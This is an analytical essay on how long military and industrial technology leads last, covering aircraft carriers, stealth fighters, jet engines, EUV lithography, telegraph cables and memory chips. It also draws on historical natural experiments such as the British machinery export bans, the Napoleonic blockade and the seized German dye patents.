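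Horowitz expects costly weapons to favour countries that are already powerful, because few others can afford them. Weapons that require a lot of reorganisation should give the first country to master them a longer lead, since rivals cannot catch up just by spending money. Such weapons can also upset the existing balance of power, because the strongest armed forces often have the most to reorganise. According to the Yale Review of International Studies' *Book Review*, Horowitz rates nuclear weapons high on cost and low on reorganisation, battleships medium on both, and aircraft carriers high on both.

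Britain invented the aircraft carrier, but its admirals had spent their careers on battleships and valued aircraft mainly for spotting where the battleships' shells fell. In 1918 Britain moved its naval airmen into the new Royal Air Force, so the navy lost the people who best understood what aircraft could do. Japan's naval airmen stayed in the navy and sat on its committees, and by 1928 the Japanese navy had officially accepted aircraft as a weapon for attacking ships. The United States also came to use carriers as floating airfields that could strike on their own. Military Strategy Magazine's *War on the Waves* notes that the three navies had similar technological opportunities, so better equipment does not explain why Britain fell behind.

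Rivals could see how aircraft carriers should be used but still found them hard to operate. The Soviet Union tried for decades and failed, and Horowitz wrote in 2018 that China was only starting to become competent after twenty years of work. Atomic bombs were also expensive, but an air force could drop one without changing much, and the Soviet Union had its own within 49 months of the United States.

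Carriers fit Horowitz's theory well, but an article in the Yale Review of International Studies questions whether they were a hard test of it. Horowitz sets the standard for success so high that hardly any country but the United States meets it, and smaller French and British carriers count for little. Organisational capacity is also vague enough to make the argument circular, because the best evidence that a navy had it is often that the navy succeeded. Some countries also lack a weapon because they do not want it. South Korea gave up its nuclear programme once it had American protection, while North Korea, which is far poorer, built a bomb.

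Horowitz's statistical test has the same difficulty. It covered 233 terrorist groups and found that younger groups, supposedly less set in their ways, were more likely to take up suicide bombing. Gilli and Gilli object in *Authors’ Response to Michael C. Horowitz* that 18 of the 41 groups that adopted it were founded after the attacks of 11 September 2001. Those groups may have formed to use such methods. When the Gillis added a rough measure of how much each group stood to gain from suicide bombing, the effect of age was no longer statistically significant in seven of nine versions of the test. This objection barely weakens the account of carriers, because Britain plainly wanted a strong navy and still made poor use of its invention.

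### Has copying become harder?

Andrea and Mauro Gilli argue in a 2019 article that how soon rivals match a weapon depends more on the period than on the type of weapon. In their view, weapons have become so complex since the late 19th century that the best ones are now much harder to copy, despite global trade and computer hacking. A combat aircraft had hundreds of components in the 1930s, tens of thousands in the 1950s and about 300,000 in the 2010s. The F-4 fighter of 1958 ran on 1,000 lines of software, and the F-22 runs on 1.7 million. Each part can interfere with others, and engineers find many of the faults only by building and testing.

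A country that wants to copy a rival's weapon needs an industry able to make it. Before the First World War, an ordinary industrial economy was enough, and even during that war Rolls-Royce, a car maker, was producing an excellent aircraft engine within a year of starting. Modern weapons require skills and machines that have few other uses. On a stealth aircraft, three screws that stick out by less than an eighth of an inch can spoil its ability to evade radar. During the Cold War, Soviet spies obtained information on how the United States made its quiet submarine propellers, but Soviet milling machines were not accurate enough to produce them.

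The copier also needs tacit knowledge, which even the original maker can lose. When the United States set out to refurbish some of its nuclear warheads, it could not reproduce a material it had made in the 1980s. It had kept few records of the process, and most of the people who knew it had retired or left. Recovering the process took ten years and more than $90 million.

To test the theory, Gilli and Gilli compare Germany's copying of the *Dreadnought* with China's attempt to match the F-22. They chose China because it should have found the task easier. German defence spending doubled between 1890 and 1916, while China's grew about tenfold between 1991 and 2017. Chinese hackers took about fifty terabytes of data from the Pentagon, including designs of stealth fighters, and China acquired the wreck of an American F-117 stealth aircraft shot down over Serbia in 1999. Russian and Israeli engineers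 also helped China.

Germany caught up in three to five years. China's J-20 fighter entered service in 2017, about twenty years after work on it began, and according to the Gillis it was still inferior. Its shape made it easier to detect from the sides and rear, and its intended engines were not ready. One had exploded in a ground test in 2015, and three of the four J-20s on display at the Zhuhai air show in November 2018 flew with Russian engines.

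These two periods start from different points. The German one begins when the *Dreadnought* entered service, and the Chinese one begins when China started its own programme, several years before the F-22 entered service. If both are measured from the leader's first ship or aircraft in service to the follower's, Germany took just under three years and China about twelve. The difference is still large and supports the theory, but it is fourfold rather than sevenfold.

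The Gillis also understate what China saved. They say the J-20 is 14 to 20% cheaper than the F-22, but the prices they quote, $100–120 million for a J-20 and $143 million for an F-22, imply 16 to 30%. Either way, the saving is modest for a country that had access to so much of the leader's work.

Farley's main objection in The Diplomat is that the *Dreadnought* combined existing technologies, while stealth required new research, so Germany may have had an easier task than China for reasons unrelated to the era. Farley thinks guided weapons would be a fairer modern comparison, and China has mastered those more quickly than stealth. Cruise and ballistic missiles, which worry many governments more than fighters do, have spread to many countries. Farley adds that the Gillis leave out export controls, which restrict what China can buy, and say little about the legal arms trade, which may spread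 technology better than spying does.

The Gillis reply in *China's Rise and Modern Military Technology* (The Diplomat, 2019) that turbines and long-range fire control were still new in 1906, and that the F-22 also built on earlier aircraft. They argue that warships were the aerospace industry of their day. These points make the comparison fairer, but one case from each period is not enough to separate the effect of the period from the other differences between the cases.

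The followers' starting points also differed. In 1906 Germany was already one of the world's leading producers of steel, chemicals and machinery, and it had been building battleships for more than a decade. In the 1990s China was a poor country whose fighter industry had mostly built Soviet designs from the 1950s and 1960s. China's delay may partly reflect how far behind it started. If so, it should have become quicker as its industry improved, whereas it should have kept struggling if complexity was the only obstacle.

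### Chinese aircraft and ships since 2019

Opinion was already divided when the Gillis' article appeared. CNAS (2019), a Washington think tank, warned that China might match American military technology, which the Soviet Union had never done. MITRE's *Arming the Eagle, Outpacing the Dragon* (2022) quoted a Pentagon assessment that China was "at, or near, the frontier of numerous advanced technologies", but still listed the difficulty of copying advanced technology among the limits on China's progress.

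China has since overcome some of the problems that the Gillis described. At the 2021 Zhuhai show, the J-20s flew with Chinese engines. By 2025 China had well over 200 J-20s, more than the number of F-22s the United States ever built. It had also developed a second stealth fighter, the J-35, and was flying prototypes of new tailless designs. An industry that could not make the J-20 work would be unlikely to build so many. The J-20 may still not be as good as the F-22, but the figures that would settle this, such as how visible each is to radar, are secret. The United States also has a newer stealth fighter, the F-35, and its manufacturer had delivered more than 1,000 of them to American and allied forces.

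In November 2025 China commissioned the *Fujian*, an aircraft carrier with electromagnetic catapults. The only other carrier in service that had them was the American *Gerald R. Ford*, which entered service in 2017. China matched the catapults about eight years later, but Horowitz's theory, which rates carriers as the hardest type of weapon to adopt, concerns what a navy can do with such equipment. China then had three carriers and the United States had eleven, whose crews use methods that go back to the Second World War.

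Chinese weapons have had little testing in combat. In May 2025 Pakistani pilots in Chinese J-10C fighters shot down at least one of India's French-made Rafales, according to American officials. The Spectator's *The frightening advance of China's military capabilities*, an opinion piece, opens with the battle and argues that China has caught up with the West or passed it. One engagement is too little evidence for so broad a claim. The J-10C is not a stealth aircraft, and its long-range missiles probably explain much of its success. That fits Farley's view that China has found missiles easier to master than stealth.

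The record since 2019 favours a limited version of the Gillis' theory. They argued that China could not catch up in a fraction of the time and at a fraction of the cost, not that it was bound to fail. China's progress did take a long time and a great deal of money, including some $22 billion for engines between 2010 and 2015. But much of that money went on factories, test equipment and trained engineers that China can use again, so the twelve years it needed for its first stealth fighter are probably a poor guide to how long the next will take. Progress has also been uneven. Defense Priorities, a think tank that favours a restrained American foreign policy, still counts undersea warfare, aerial refuelling and landing troops from the sea among the Chinese navy's weaknesses.

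## Industries whose leaders stayed ahead for decades

British and American companies have made the best engines for jet airliners since the 1950s, and China, which has also had trouble with the J-20's engines, still has to import the engines for its own airliner. Leads have also lasted in two other industries. The Dutch company ASML is the only source of the machines that print the finest features on computer chips, and Britain dominated the world's undersea telegraph cables for about sixty years. By contrast, the lead in memory chips passed from the United States to Japan and then to South Korea in under thirty years, even though they are also very hard to make.

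### Jet engines

Most large airliners use engines from Rolls-Royce of Britain, the American firms GE Aerospace and Pratt & Whitney, or CFM International, which GE owns jointly with Safran of France. AirInsight's *Breaking Into Duopolies in Commercial Aviation* describes two duopolies, with Rolls-Royce and GE supplying engines for wide-body aircraft and CFM and Pratt & Whitney supplying them for narrow-body ones. A group of allied countries therefore shares the lead, which is about seventy years old.

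Materials are one reason the leading jet engine makers have stayed ahead. The gas that drives a modern engine's turbine is hotter than the melting point of the metal blades. The blades survive because their makers cast each one as a single crystal of nickel alloy, run cooling air through channels inside it and coat it with ceramic. A rival can buy an engine and measure its blades, but it can't work out from them the temperatures and timings used to make them, which engineers learn through years of failed castings. GE's first jet engine, in the 1940s, produced 1,250 pounds of thrust, and its GE90-115B produces more than 115,000, according to Faster Than Normal, a website of business profiles.

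Testing requirements and service records also protect the leading engine makers. Regulators approve a new engine only after it has been tested with water, birds and ice, and at high altitude. Airlines also want to know how an engine wears and what repairs will cost, because they keep it for decades. The established makers' engines have flown billions of hours, as Batchelor notes in a survey of the industry. A newcomer can build such a record only by winning customers, who want to see the record before they buy.

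Even established engine makers struggle to enter a new part of the market. Rolls-Royce has been out of the narrow-body business for about fifteen years and is developing a new engine to return. Incumbents earn enough to pay for the next generation of engines. The consultancy AlixPartners calculates that five engine makers earned 47% of all profits in commercial aerospace in 2025, or about $18 billion.

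China is developing the CJ-1000A to replace CFM's LEAP-1C engine on its C919 airliner. The CJ-1000A has passed most of the tests that the Chinese regulator requires. Yu (于, 2026), in *C919距离用上国产发动机，又近了一步*, an article for the Chinese news site Guancha, relays an industry forecast that approval will come in 2027 or 2028. The engine must then pass flight tests on the C919. The regulator must also approve the aircraft again, since a new engine changes the loads on the airframe and the airflow over the wing, and check that the factory can produce engines of consistent quality. The Star's *China’s jet engine powers towards certification and test flights, sources say* (2026) likewise treats certification as one step in a long process leading to commercial use.

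The CJ-1000A's designers are aiming for 7% lower fuel consumption than the LEAP-1C. LEAP engines entered airline service in 2016, so if the CJ-1000A met that target and began carrying passengers in 2030, China would be at most fourteen years behind. But airlines will learn the engine's real fuel and repair costs only by flying it. China has gone further with small engines. Its AES100, which powers a tiltrotor aircraft, already has Chinese certificates for design and production, according to the state-run Global Times' *China’s homegrown AES100 engine completes first flight test using domestically produced SAF* (2026).

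China may not need to match the leading engine makers to get what it wants. The United States briefly stopped exports of CFM's LEAP-1C engine to China in 2025. Wang Jian, a former chief engineer at a China Southern Airlines base, says the aim of developing Chinese engines is to secure supply and give airlines more choice, not to replace every imported engine. An adequate Chinese engine would achieve that even if CFM's remained better, so the leading makers could lose their leverage over China well before China catches up.

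### Extreme ultraviolet lithography

A lithography machine prints circuits by projecting a pattern of light onto a silicon wafer, and light of a shorter wavelength can print finer features. Extreme ultraviolet (EUV) light has a wavelength of 13.5 nanometres, compared with 193 for the deep ultraviolet (DUV) light used in the best machines of the previous kind. An ASML machine produces EUV light by firing a laser at microscopic droplets of molten tin, which turns the tin into a glowing plasma. Air and glass absorb EUV light, so the machine has to produce it in a vacuum and steer it with extremely smooth mirrors.

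Extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography took more than thirty years to get right. Researchers in Japan printed the first patterns with EUV light in the mid-1980s. ASML delivered its first prototypes in 2006, and the industry hoped to use EUV in production by about 2010, but it was delayed by almost a decade. Van Gerven (2025), in *ASML’s road to 1000-watt EUV source power*, attributes most of the delay to the light source, which was too weak. Its power had started at less than 10 watts, according to ASML's *EUV light source engineers win Leibinger international award*.

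ASML relied on other firms to solve the problem. The American firm Cymer began work on the tin-droplet source, and ASML bought Cymer in 2012 to speed up development, as van Gerven (2025) recounts in *XLight secures $40M to develop EUV light source*. The German companies Trumpf and Zeiss supplied the laser and the mirrors, respectively. A rival would have to reproduce the work of all these firms as well as ASML's own, and then make the parts function together.

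CGTN (2026), a Chinese state broadcaster, still calls ASML the only maker of commercial EUV machines. ASML is also improving the machines: in February 2026 it demonstrated a 1,000-watt light source, compared with 600 watts for its best industrial source, as van Gerven (2026) reports in *ASML hits 1,000 W in EUV source proof of concept*. But chipmakers have used EUV in mass production only since about 2019, so the monopoly is roughly seven years old and is better evidence that entering an industry can take decades than that a lead can last that long.

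China cannot buy EUV machines because of export controls, so it is trying to build its own. TechRepublic's *Inside China’s ‘Manhattan Project’* (2025), summarising a Reuters investigation, reports that a laboratory in Shenzhen completed a prototype in early 2025. By that December the prototype could generate EUV light but had not made a working chip. The team included former ASML engineers, and the telecoms company Huawei coordinated thousands more people across the country. Asia Times reports that the government wanted chips from the machine by 2028, but people close to the project thought 2030 more realistic.

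Others expect China to take much longer. *China's EUV "breakthrough"?* (Van Gerven, 2025) objects that emitting the right light is a long way from printing chips. According to Tom's Hardware's *China startup demoes prototype EUV light source*, the Chinese start-up Langdao Silex showed a light source of just over 15 watts in October 2026 and hopes to commercialise it in three to five years. ASML's best source is about forty times as powerful. Experts interviewed for *China talks up EUV progress, but gap with ASML remains wide* (Jo, 2026) doubt that China can build a viable machine within ten years. They suspect that some announcements are meant to attract funding or to persuade the United States that its restrictions are pointless.

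ASML's history suggests that 2030 is too early for China. ASML took about thirteen years to go from its first prototypes to mass production, and at that pace China would reach mass production in about 2038. China could be faster, because it knows which method works and has hired people who have used it. Stolen designs and the knowledge that a bomb would work similarly helped the Soviet Union build its own. But a lithography machine, unlike a bomb, has to print wafers almost without interruption for years, with very few faults.

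China is closer in the older DUV technology. Potkin reported for Reuters in July 2026, in *China starts production of home-grown immersion DUV chipmaking tools*, that a state-owned company in Shanghai had begun producing machines that print through a layer of water, which sharpens the pattern, though they were still far from matching ASML's. The company planned to make about five in 2026 and twenty in 2027. ASML makes 130 a year, according to James (2026) in *Chinese chipmaking tool roadmaps examined*. Analysts cited by Liu (2026), in *China’s DUV progress not the biggest threat to ASML, analysts say*, do not think the Chinese machines threaten ASML's dominance.

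Chipmakers can print finer features with DUV machines by exposing the same layer several times. SMIC, China's largest chipmaker, produces an advanced phone chip this way. TechInsights' *Can China even build data center AI chips?* (2026) argues that the same process will not be viable for the much larger chips in AI data centres, because too many would be faulty. ASML's lead therefore matters most for large chips, where a few defects ruin more of the output.

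### Britain's telegraph cables

Britain's advantage in telegraphy came from owning the network. The first lasting cable across the Atlantic opened in 1866, and by the early 1890s British companies owned about two thirds of the world's undersea cables. In 1902 Britain completed the All-Red Line, a route around the world that came ashore only on British territory. (Maps of the time showed the empire in red.)

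Reddy explains in a short essay that Britain's cable network was hard for others to replace because cables were expensive and a network that already reached everywhere was more useful to each customer than a new one with a few routes. Britain also controlled many of the places where cables could land, as well as the relay stations and much of the capacity to lay and repair cables. It could use prices, routing and censorship to decide whose messages travelled quickly and cheaply, without needing a treaty.

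By 1914, Britain no longer had much of a technology lead in undersea telegraph cables. Germany could make and lay its own, and had two across the Atlantic. But they ran through the English Channel, where a British ship cut Germany's cables on 5 August, the day after Britain declared war. Germany then had to send much of its overseas traffic along routes that Britain could monitor or block. In January 1917 the German foreign minister offered Mexico an alliance against the United States in a telegram that travelled over an American diplomatic line through Britain. British codebreakers read it, and its publication helped bring the United States into the war.

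Reddy attributes the end of Britain's power over undersea cables to radio, rival cables and a growing reluctance to depend on a foreign network. Radio did the most commercial damage. Long-distance shortwave services opened in 1926 and were so much cheaper that the cable companies merged with their radio competitor three years later. Britain's cable network had given it an advantage for about sixty years, but the network lost much of its value once messages could travel without a cable. Undersea cables are essential again because they carry nearly all internet traffic between continents, but no country controls them as Britain once did.

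### Memory chips

American firms created the market for dynamic random-access memory (DRAM), the chips that hold the data a computer is working on, and led it from 1970. Japanese firms overtook them in the early 1980s. Samsung of South Korea became the largest producer in 1992, and South Korea passed Japan as a country later in that decade. The American lead lasted a little over ten years, the Japanese lead about fifteen, and the Korean lead more than twenty-five so far.

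The newcomers relied on foreign technology. In the early decades of Japan's chip industry, its trade ministry decided which Japanese firms could license foreign technology, and it forced changes in those firms' favour in 40% of the agreements it reviewed. Korean companies made 22 technology alliances with foreign firms between 1983 and 1985 and bought American companies for their engineers. *Industrial Policy in the Global Semiconductor Sector* (Goldberg, Juhász and colleagues, 2026) recounts this history and finds no country outside the United States that built a chip industry without substantial foreign technology. Japan and South Korea were American allies, and American firms were often willing to sell or share what they knew.

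Many Americans feared that Japan's lead in chips would perpetuate itself. When a firm starts making a new chip, as many as 90% may be faulty, but with experience the figure can fall below 10%. If Japanese firms sold the most chips, they would gain the most experience, have the lowest costs and sell even more. Fourteen American companies responded in 1987 by forming Sematech, a joint research body with $100 million a year from the government, as Irwin and Klenow (1996) describe in *High-tech R&D subsidies*.

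The same economists had already tested the idea behind this fear. Irwin and Klenow (1994), in *Learning-by-Doing Spillovers in the Semiconductor Industry*, used quarterly sales from 1974 to 1992 for 32 firms and seven generations of memory chip. They treated a firm's experience as its own past output plus a fraction of everyone else's. With their average estimates, this is

experience = own output + 0.28 × output of other firms in the same country + 0.32 × output of foreign firms

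and unit cost falls by about 20% each time experience doubles. A firm learns about three times as much from a chip of its own as from a rival's, and the rival's nationality makes almost no difference. Other firms' combined output is so large, however, that most of a typical firm's experience comes from them.

In the earlier example of a leader with 800 units and a follower with 100, the follower's unit cost was nearly twice the leader's. If the two are in different countries and learn from each other at these rates, the leader's experience is equivalent to 832 units (800 + 0.32 × 100) and the follower's to 356 (100 + 0.32 × 800). The follower's unit cost is then only about 31% higher than the leader's.

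Even that advantage seldom lasted. Irwin and Klenow found that experience with one generation of chip helped substantially with the next in only two of seven cases, and a new generation arrived every three to five years. When the industry moved from 16-kilobit to 64-kilobit chips, seven firms entered and five left. Only one of the sixteen American firms in the data, Texas Instruments, sold every generation, compared with three of the ten Japanese firms. But Japanese firms did not learn faster than others from the same amount of experience, so faster learning does not explain their success.

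Irwin and Klenow's averages are more reliable than their detailed results. They had no data on costs, so they inferred costs from prices and market shares using a standard model of competition. When they allowed for general progress over time, the average learning rate barely changed, but the estimates for single generations ranged from 1% to 32%. *Learning by Doing and Multiproduction Effects Over the Life Cycle* finds less learning in the same industry after accounting for firms making several kinds of chip at once. Gruber (1998), in *Learning by Doing and Spillovers*, studied another type of memory chip and also found that nationality makes little difference to what firms learn from each other, but found that experience does carry over between generations.

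Goldberg and colleagues, using data from 2004 to 2019 on firms that manufacture chips for others, estimate a similar learning rate of about 22%. They too find that much of the learning crosses borders and, like Gruber, that experience with one technology helps with others. They warn that knowledge crosses borders partly because firms license it, work together and hire each other's engineers, and that firms can stop doing these things. This warning applies to all these estimates. If firms did stop, the 31% in the example would move back towards double.

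### Why memory chips changed hands and jet engines did not

The ratings in this table are rough judgements.

| | Jet engines | EUV lithography | Telegraph cables | Memory chips |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Length of lead | About 70 years | About 7 years in mass production | About 60 years | US just over 10, Japan about 15, South Korea more than 25 |
| Tacit knowledge | High | High | Moderate | High |
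| Interdependent suppliers | Many, mostly in allied countries | Many, some without a rival | Few | Many, but most sell to any chipmaker |
| Cost of entry | Very high | Very high | High | High, and rising |
| Control of a network | Partial, through repairs and spare parts | Little | Decisive | None |

Tacit knowledge cannot explain the difference on its own, because memory chips require a great deal of it and Japan and South Korea still caught up. *Process Innovation and Learning by Doing in Semiconductor Manufacturing* finds that chipmakers learn through deliberate effort, and that some of the knowledge is lost even when a firm moves a process between its own sites. High cost alone does not explain the difference either, since large companies with government support could afford it.

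Whether a newcomer could buy what it lacked seems to have mattered more. In the 1980s a Korean firm could license an American chip design and buy the equipment to make the chip. It could also sell its chips easily, because memory chips are standard parts and a computer maker can swap one brand for another. Nobody could buy the light source of an ASML machine or the billions of hours that airliner engines had spent in service. In 1914 Germany could buy or make cables, but it had no safe route for them past the British navy.

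Each new generation of memory chips also helped followers by making part of the leader's experience obsolete. Engine makers, by contrast, introduce new designs much less often and carry over more of the old design each time.

South Korea's long lead in memory chips complicates this explanation, because the industry still has new generations and standard designs. One possible reason for the lead is that fewer rivals remain. *The impact of market demand and innovation on market structure* (Siebert and Zulehner, 2009) reports that the number of firms rose over the early generations and then fell. A new factory also costs far more now than it did in the 1980s. In shipbuilding, experience seemed to protect leaders less as the industry matured. In memory chips, it may have come to protect them more, because each generation is harder to make than the last, while the design of a bulk carrier has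 changed little in decades.

### The leaders missing from these histories

These examples don't show how often leads survive, because that also depends on how many leaders fell behind. Suppose ten industries have kept the same leader for fifty years. If twelve leaders began with similar advantages, 83% survived, but if two hundred did, only 5% survived.

Some of the missing leaders and contenders came from these same industries. Soviet engine makers had decades of experience and a protected market, but their Russian successors' share fell from 11% in 2000 to 2% in 2014, according to AirInsight's *The Engine Game*. In February 2015, Japan's Gigaphoton was one of two major developers of EUV light sources. *EUV bet settled as source powers climb* (2015) reports that Gigaphoton's prototype had reached 140 watts, the level many people thought mass production required, though it ran only half the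 time. Nikon, also Japanese, built EUV test machines but never sold one for mass production. All three had plenty of tacit knowledge and worked in fields that were expensive to enter, so someone who looked only at ASML and Rolls-Royce would overrate the protection these advantages give.

Another problem is that nobody knows how long current leads will last. ASML's monopoly in mass production has lasted at least seven years, and it could end in 2030 or outlast the technology. Estimating a survival rate would require a list of every industry's leaders at some past date, such as 1970, including those most people have forgotten.

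## Export bans, blockades and seized patents as tests of whether a lead can be protected

ASML and Rolls-Royce each had several advantages at once, so their histories cannot show which advantage kept rivals away. A better test is a natural experiment, in which an event such as a war changes some producers' access to the leader but not others'.

Peacetime comparisons are less reliable because access to foreign technology is seldom accidental. Countries that buy a lot of foreign machinery usually have engineers who can use it, and a government that protects an industry may have picked one that would have succeeded anyway. Wartime comparisons avoid part of this problem because governments at war usually restrict trade to hurt an enemy rather than to help a promising industry.

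Britain's bans on exporting skills and machines are weaker evidence because they came in gradually and applied to every foreign country, leaving no obvious comparison group. But they lasted more than a century, and the ways people broke them show which kinds of knowledge were hard to move.

### Britain's bans on artisans and machines

Between 1695 and 1799, Parliament passed ten major laws against the emigration of artisans and the export of machinery, according to David Jeremy's *British Textile Technology Transmission to the United States* (1973). In 1719 it banned recruiting artisans for work abroad, after the Scottish financier John Law took 200 to 300 people to France. An act of 1750 banned the export of "tools and engines", and later acts added equipment for cotton and linen. A recruiter risked a £500 fine and a year in prison. Someone who exported a machine could lose it, be fined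 £200 and go to prison for a year. An artisan who emigrated could lose his nationality and property.

Many artisans left Britain despite the laws against it. *Artisans Abroad* (Bensimon, 2023) cites research that traced about 1,000 British artisans and manufacturers who moved to France between 1710 and 1800. One of them, John Holker, smuggled in workers from his native Lancashire, introduced the main British spinning machines and became a French nobleman. William Cockerill, a Lancashire mechanic, tried Sweden and Russia before settling in what is now Belgium in 1798. He and his sons built textile machines there for the French market. By the late 1830s his son John employed more than 2,000 people at a works with its own mines and coke ovens.

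Port officials could not easily tell a skilled artisan from a labourer. The threat of prosecution also discouraged emigrants from coming home, so the law helped keep British skills abroad. Smugglers took machines across the Channel in fishing boats, in pieces or under false descriptions. *Export Controls During the Industrial Revolution*, a blog post about Jeremy's research, mentions that smugglers could insure themselves against discovery.

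Parliament lifted the ban on artisans emigrating in 1824, but textile manufacturers persuaded it to keep the ban on exporting machinery. Joseph Hume, the member of Parliament who had led the campaign against both bans, said it would be wiser to send the machines abroad and keep the workmen at home. Exporters could apply for licences until Parliament abolished the machinery ban in 1843. They made 2,098 applications from 1825 onwards, and the government refused only 10% of them.

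Jeremy (1977), in *Damming the Flood*, concludes that Britain's policy became increasingly contradictory and unenforceable despite its officials' ingenuity. Other export bans could still work. Britain had a small customs service and was trying to control fairly simple machines. A modern government can track goods much better, and a chipmaking machine contains thousands of parts that no smuggler could easily replace.

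### How long the bans held

The bans did not permanently stop any of the main textile technologies from spreading. Jeremy's *Transatlantic Industrial Revolution* traces four of them, including cotton spinning and the power loom, and all four reached the United States. By the early 19th century, American improvements were also reaching Britain. But a ban that only delays a rival may still be worth having, and the delays varied widely.

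The spinning jenny, a wooden frame that spins several threads at once, reached Philadelphia less than five years after James Hargreaves patented it in England in June 1770. Joseph Hague sailed from Liverpool in May 1774 and had built the city's first known jenny by the following year. In April 1775, a Philadelphia magazine published another builder's design that already improved on the English patent. A spinning mule, a more complicated machine that made finer yarn, arrived from England in 1783, but Hague could not put it together.

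Richard Arkwright patented his water frame in 1769, but it took 21 years for the machine to run well in America. It needed rollers, gears and a water wheel that all worked together, and American copies ran badly until Samuel Slater arrived from Derbyshire, where he had been an apprentice in a spinning mill. Slater had decided to emigrate after reading in a newspaper that Pennsylvania had rewarded a machine builder. He left in 1789, by most accounts without any drawings, and had water-powered frames spinning cotton in Rhode Island by the end of 1790.

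British experts disagreed about what a foreigner needed to copy a machine. London engineers told Parliament in 1824 that the French could work from drawings in encyclopaedias. Manufacturers from Manchester and Glasgow replied that even a scale model was not enough and a copier needed a full-size machine. William Fairbairn, a Manchester millwright, said the French had obtained English machines but "have failed in setting them to work". Jeremy suspects that the Londoners overrated foreign workshops, which did not yet have the precision tools the Londoners used.

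Ironmaking took longer still. Bensimon estimates that British iron technology was about 35 years ahead of French in the late 1810s. Georges Dufaud, a French ironmaster, toured a large works in Wales in 1817 and then brought over about fifty British workers, although recruiting them was still a crime. He told a French inquiry in the late 1820s that the French workers he had hired in their early twenties still wasted more fuel and iron than the British ones. He thought their children would be just as good as the British. The officials he was addressing were deciding whether to keep high duties on British iron, so he had a reason to stress the difficulties. Even so, his account is consistent with ironmaking depending on tacit knowledge that workers pick up over years at a furnace.

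The bans account for at most part of these delays, because wars, small markets, cheap labour and the secrecy of British firms also slowed the followers. Jeremy's *The Invention and Diffusion of New Technology in the Global Cotton Industry* describes secretiveness as the greatest barrier to the spread of cotton machinery, and many mill owners kept strangers out without any law requiring it.

French productivity after 1843 also suggests that the bans were not the main obstacle. In the late 1850s French cotton spinners still produced only about 40% as much per worker as British ones, roughly the level Britain had reached in 1830, according to figures from the economic historian Nicholas Crafts. *The Napoleonic blockade & the infant industry argument* (2016), by Pseudoerasmus, an anonymous writer on economic history, quotes these figures. France was nearly thirty years behind, even though it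 had been free to hire British workers for more than thirty years and to buy British machines for about fifteen. Pseudoerasmus also points out that New England faced the same bans as France but adopted ring spinning, a faster method, well before Lancashire did.

### The Napoleonic blockade

In 1806, while Britain was trying to keep its machines at home, Napoleon closed the ports of the Continent to British goods because his navy was too weak to blockade British ports. France lost much of its access to cheap British yarn but kept the British machines and workers it already had.

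French mills had been struggling against British competition. Around 1790, France had about 900 spinning jennies and Britain about 18,000. Just before the blockade, French machine-spun yarn cost at least twice as much in Paris as British yarn did in London.

The blockade worked much better in the north than in the south. French troops could usually close the North Sea coast, but the British navy controlled the Mediterranean, and after 1808 a revolt against French rule opened Spain to British traders. Yarn that had crossed the Channel now reached northern France by long detours, while supplies to the south changed much less. *Temporary Protection and Technology Adoption* (Réka Juhász, 2015) uses this difference to estimate how protection from British competition affected French spinning.

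Juhász reconstructed the trade routes from a shipping newspaper and calculated each French department's effective distance from London before and during the wars. (A department is an administrative district.) Sea transport was cheap, so a kilometre by sea counts as only 0.15 of a kilometre by land. The average effective distance rose from 379 to 1,055 kilometres. Juhász then compared the number of spindles, the part of the machine that twists the thread, in 1803 and 1812:

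spindles per 1,000 people = department effect + year effect + 33 × ln(effective distance)

The department effect removes permanent differences, such as a good river, and the year effect removes changes common to the whole empire. By the remaining term, a department whose effective distance doubled gained about 23 more spindles per 1,000 people than one whose distance stayed the same (33 × ln 2 ≈ 23). The estimated difference in gains between departments at the 25th and 75th percentiles of increases in distance is about as many spindles as the average department had in 1812.

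Spinning capacity in the empire rose from 380,000 spindles to about 1.4 million. In 1803 the two largest spinning departments were near Lyon, in the south. By 1812 the two largest were on or near the Channel, and mills near the Spanish border were going bankrupt. Government favour cannot explain the boom, since Napoleon disliked cotton's dependence on imports and taxed raw cotton heavily. Juhász also found no similar shift in wool spinning or leather, which were less exposed to British trade and had no new technology to adopt. This makes it less likely that the shift in cotton came from some other wartime change that helped northern industry in general.

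The blockade's effect outlasted the war. Each extra spindle that a department owed to the blockade in 1812 led to two or three extra in 1840 and five or six in 1887. French spinning grew about threefold from 1812 to 1840 and fivefold from 1812 to 1887, so the sheltered departments roughly kept their head start. These long-run estimates are rougher than the wartime ones because they use fewer departments and a weaker statistical link. Juhász's published version (2018) also finds higher industrial income per person in these departments up to the second half of the 19th century, but not later.

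Cutting off a leader's goods can therefore help build up a rival. British yarn had been so cheap that few French mills could make a profit while they learned. Once it became expensive, new firms entered and their workers gained experience. The lake shipyards in Hanlon's research had benefited from the same kind of shelter. Some British industrialists feared that their own country's bans would push other countries into developing machinery for themselves, according to Grace's Guide's *Expatriate British Engineers in the Industrial Revolution*. Critics of American limits on AI chip sales to China make a similar argument today.

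The blockade created a large but not very efficient rival in France. France kept British cotton goods out until 1860, and in the 1850s its cotton yarn and cloth still cost about 25% more than Britain's, even though French wages were more than a third lower. Production could also count as "mechanised" when workers turned the machines by hand. Pseudoerasmus thinks that decades of protection after the war may have kept French mills backward, because they didn't have to match British prices. Juhász accepts that France could not compete with Britain in cloth, but doubts that it would have moved into factory production so early without the blockade.

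The result also depended on earlier efforts by France's government and mill owners, who had spent years acquiring British machines and recruiting people who could build and run them. In a country without such people, a blockade might only have made yarn more expensive. Juhász told the American Economic Association (2017) that multinational firms now move technology and staff between countries much more easily, so a lagging country today may be able to catch up without this kind of protection.

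### German dye patents in American hands

The First World War also tested whether patents could protect a lead, in this case Germany's in synthetic dyes. The English chemist William Perkin made the first successful synthetic dye in 1856, but German firms took the lead in the 1870s and were making more than 80% of the world's dyes by 1913. They had large research laboratories, many trained chemists and thousands of foreign patents, which American firms could read but not legally use.

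In 1917 Congress passed the Trading with the Enemy Act, which allowed the government to seize German-owned patents and license them to American firms. Moser and Voena (2012), in *Compulsory Licensing*, examined nearly 130,000 chemical inventions. To estimate the effect of licensing, they took the change in patents by American inventors in narrow fields of chemistry where American firms received licences, and subtracted the change in fields without licences. This removes the effect of anything that helped American chemistry in general, such as wartime demand or tariffs, as long as it helped both groups of fields equally.

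American inventors produced about 20% more patents in the licensed fields than they otherwise would have. Most of the increase came only in the late 1920s and the 1930s, roughly a decade after the seizures. A patent is supposed to explain an invention well enough for others to use it, but German firms had disclosed as little as they could, so the Americans still had to discover which temperatures, catalysts and purities worked in a factory.

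Some companies tried to buy this knowledge. In 1921 the American company DuPont hired several chemists away from the German firm Bayer at far higher salaries, and the German authorities tried to stop them from leaving. Britain had faced the same problem with its artisans two centuries earlier.

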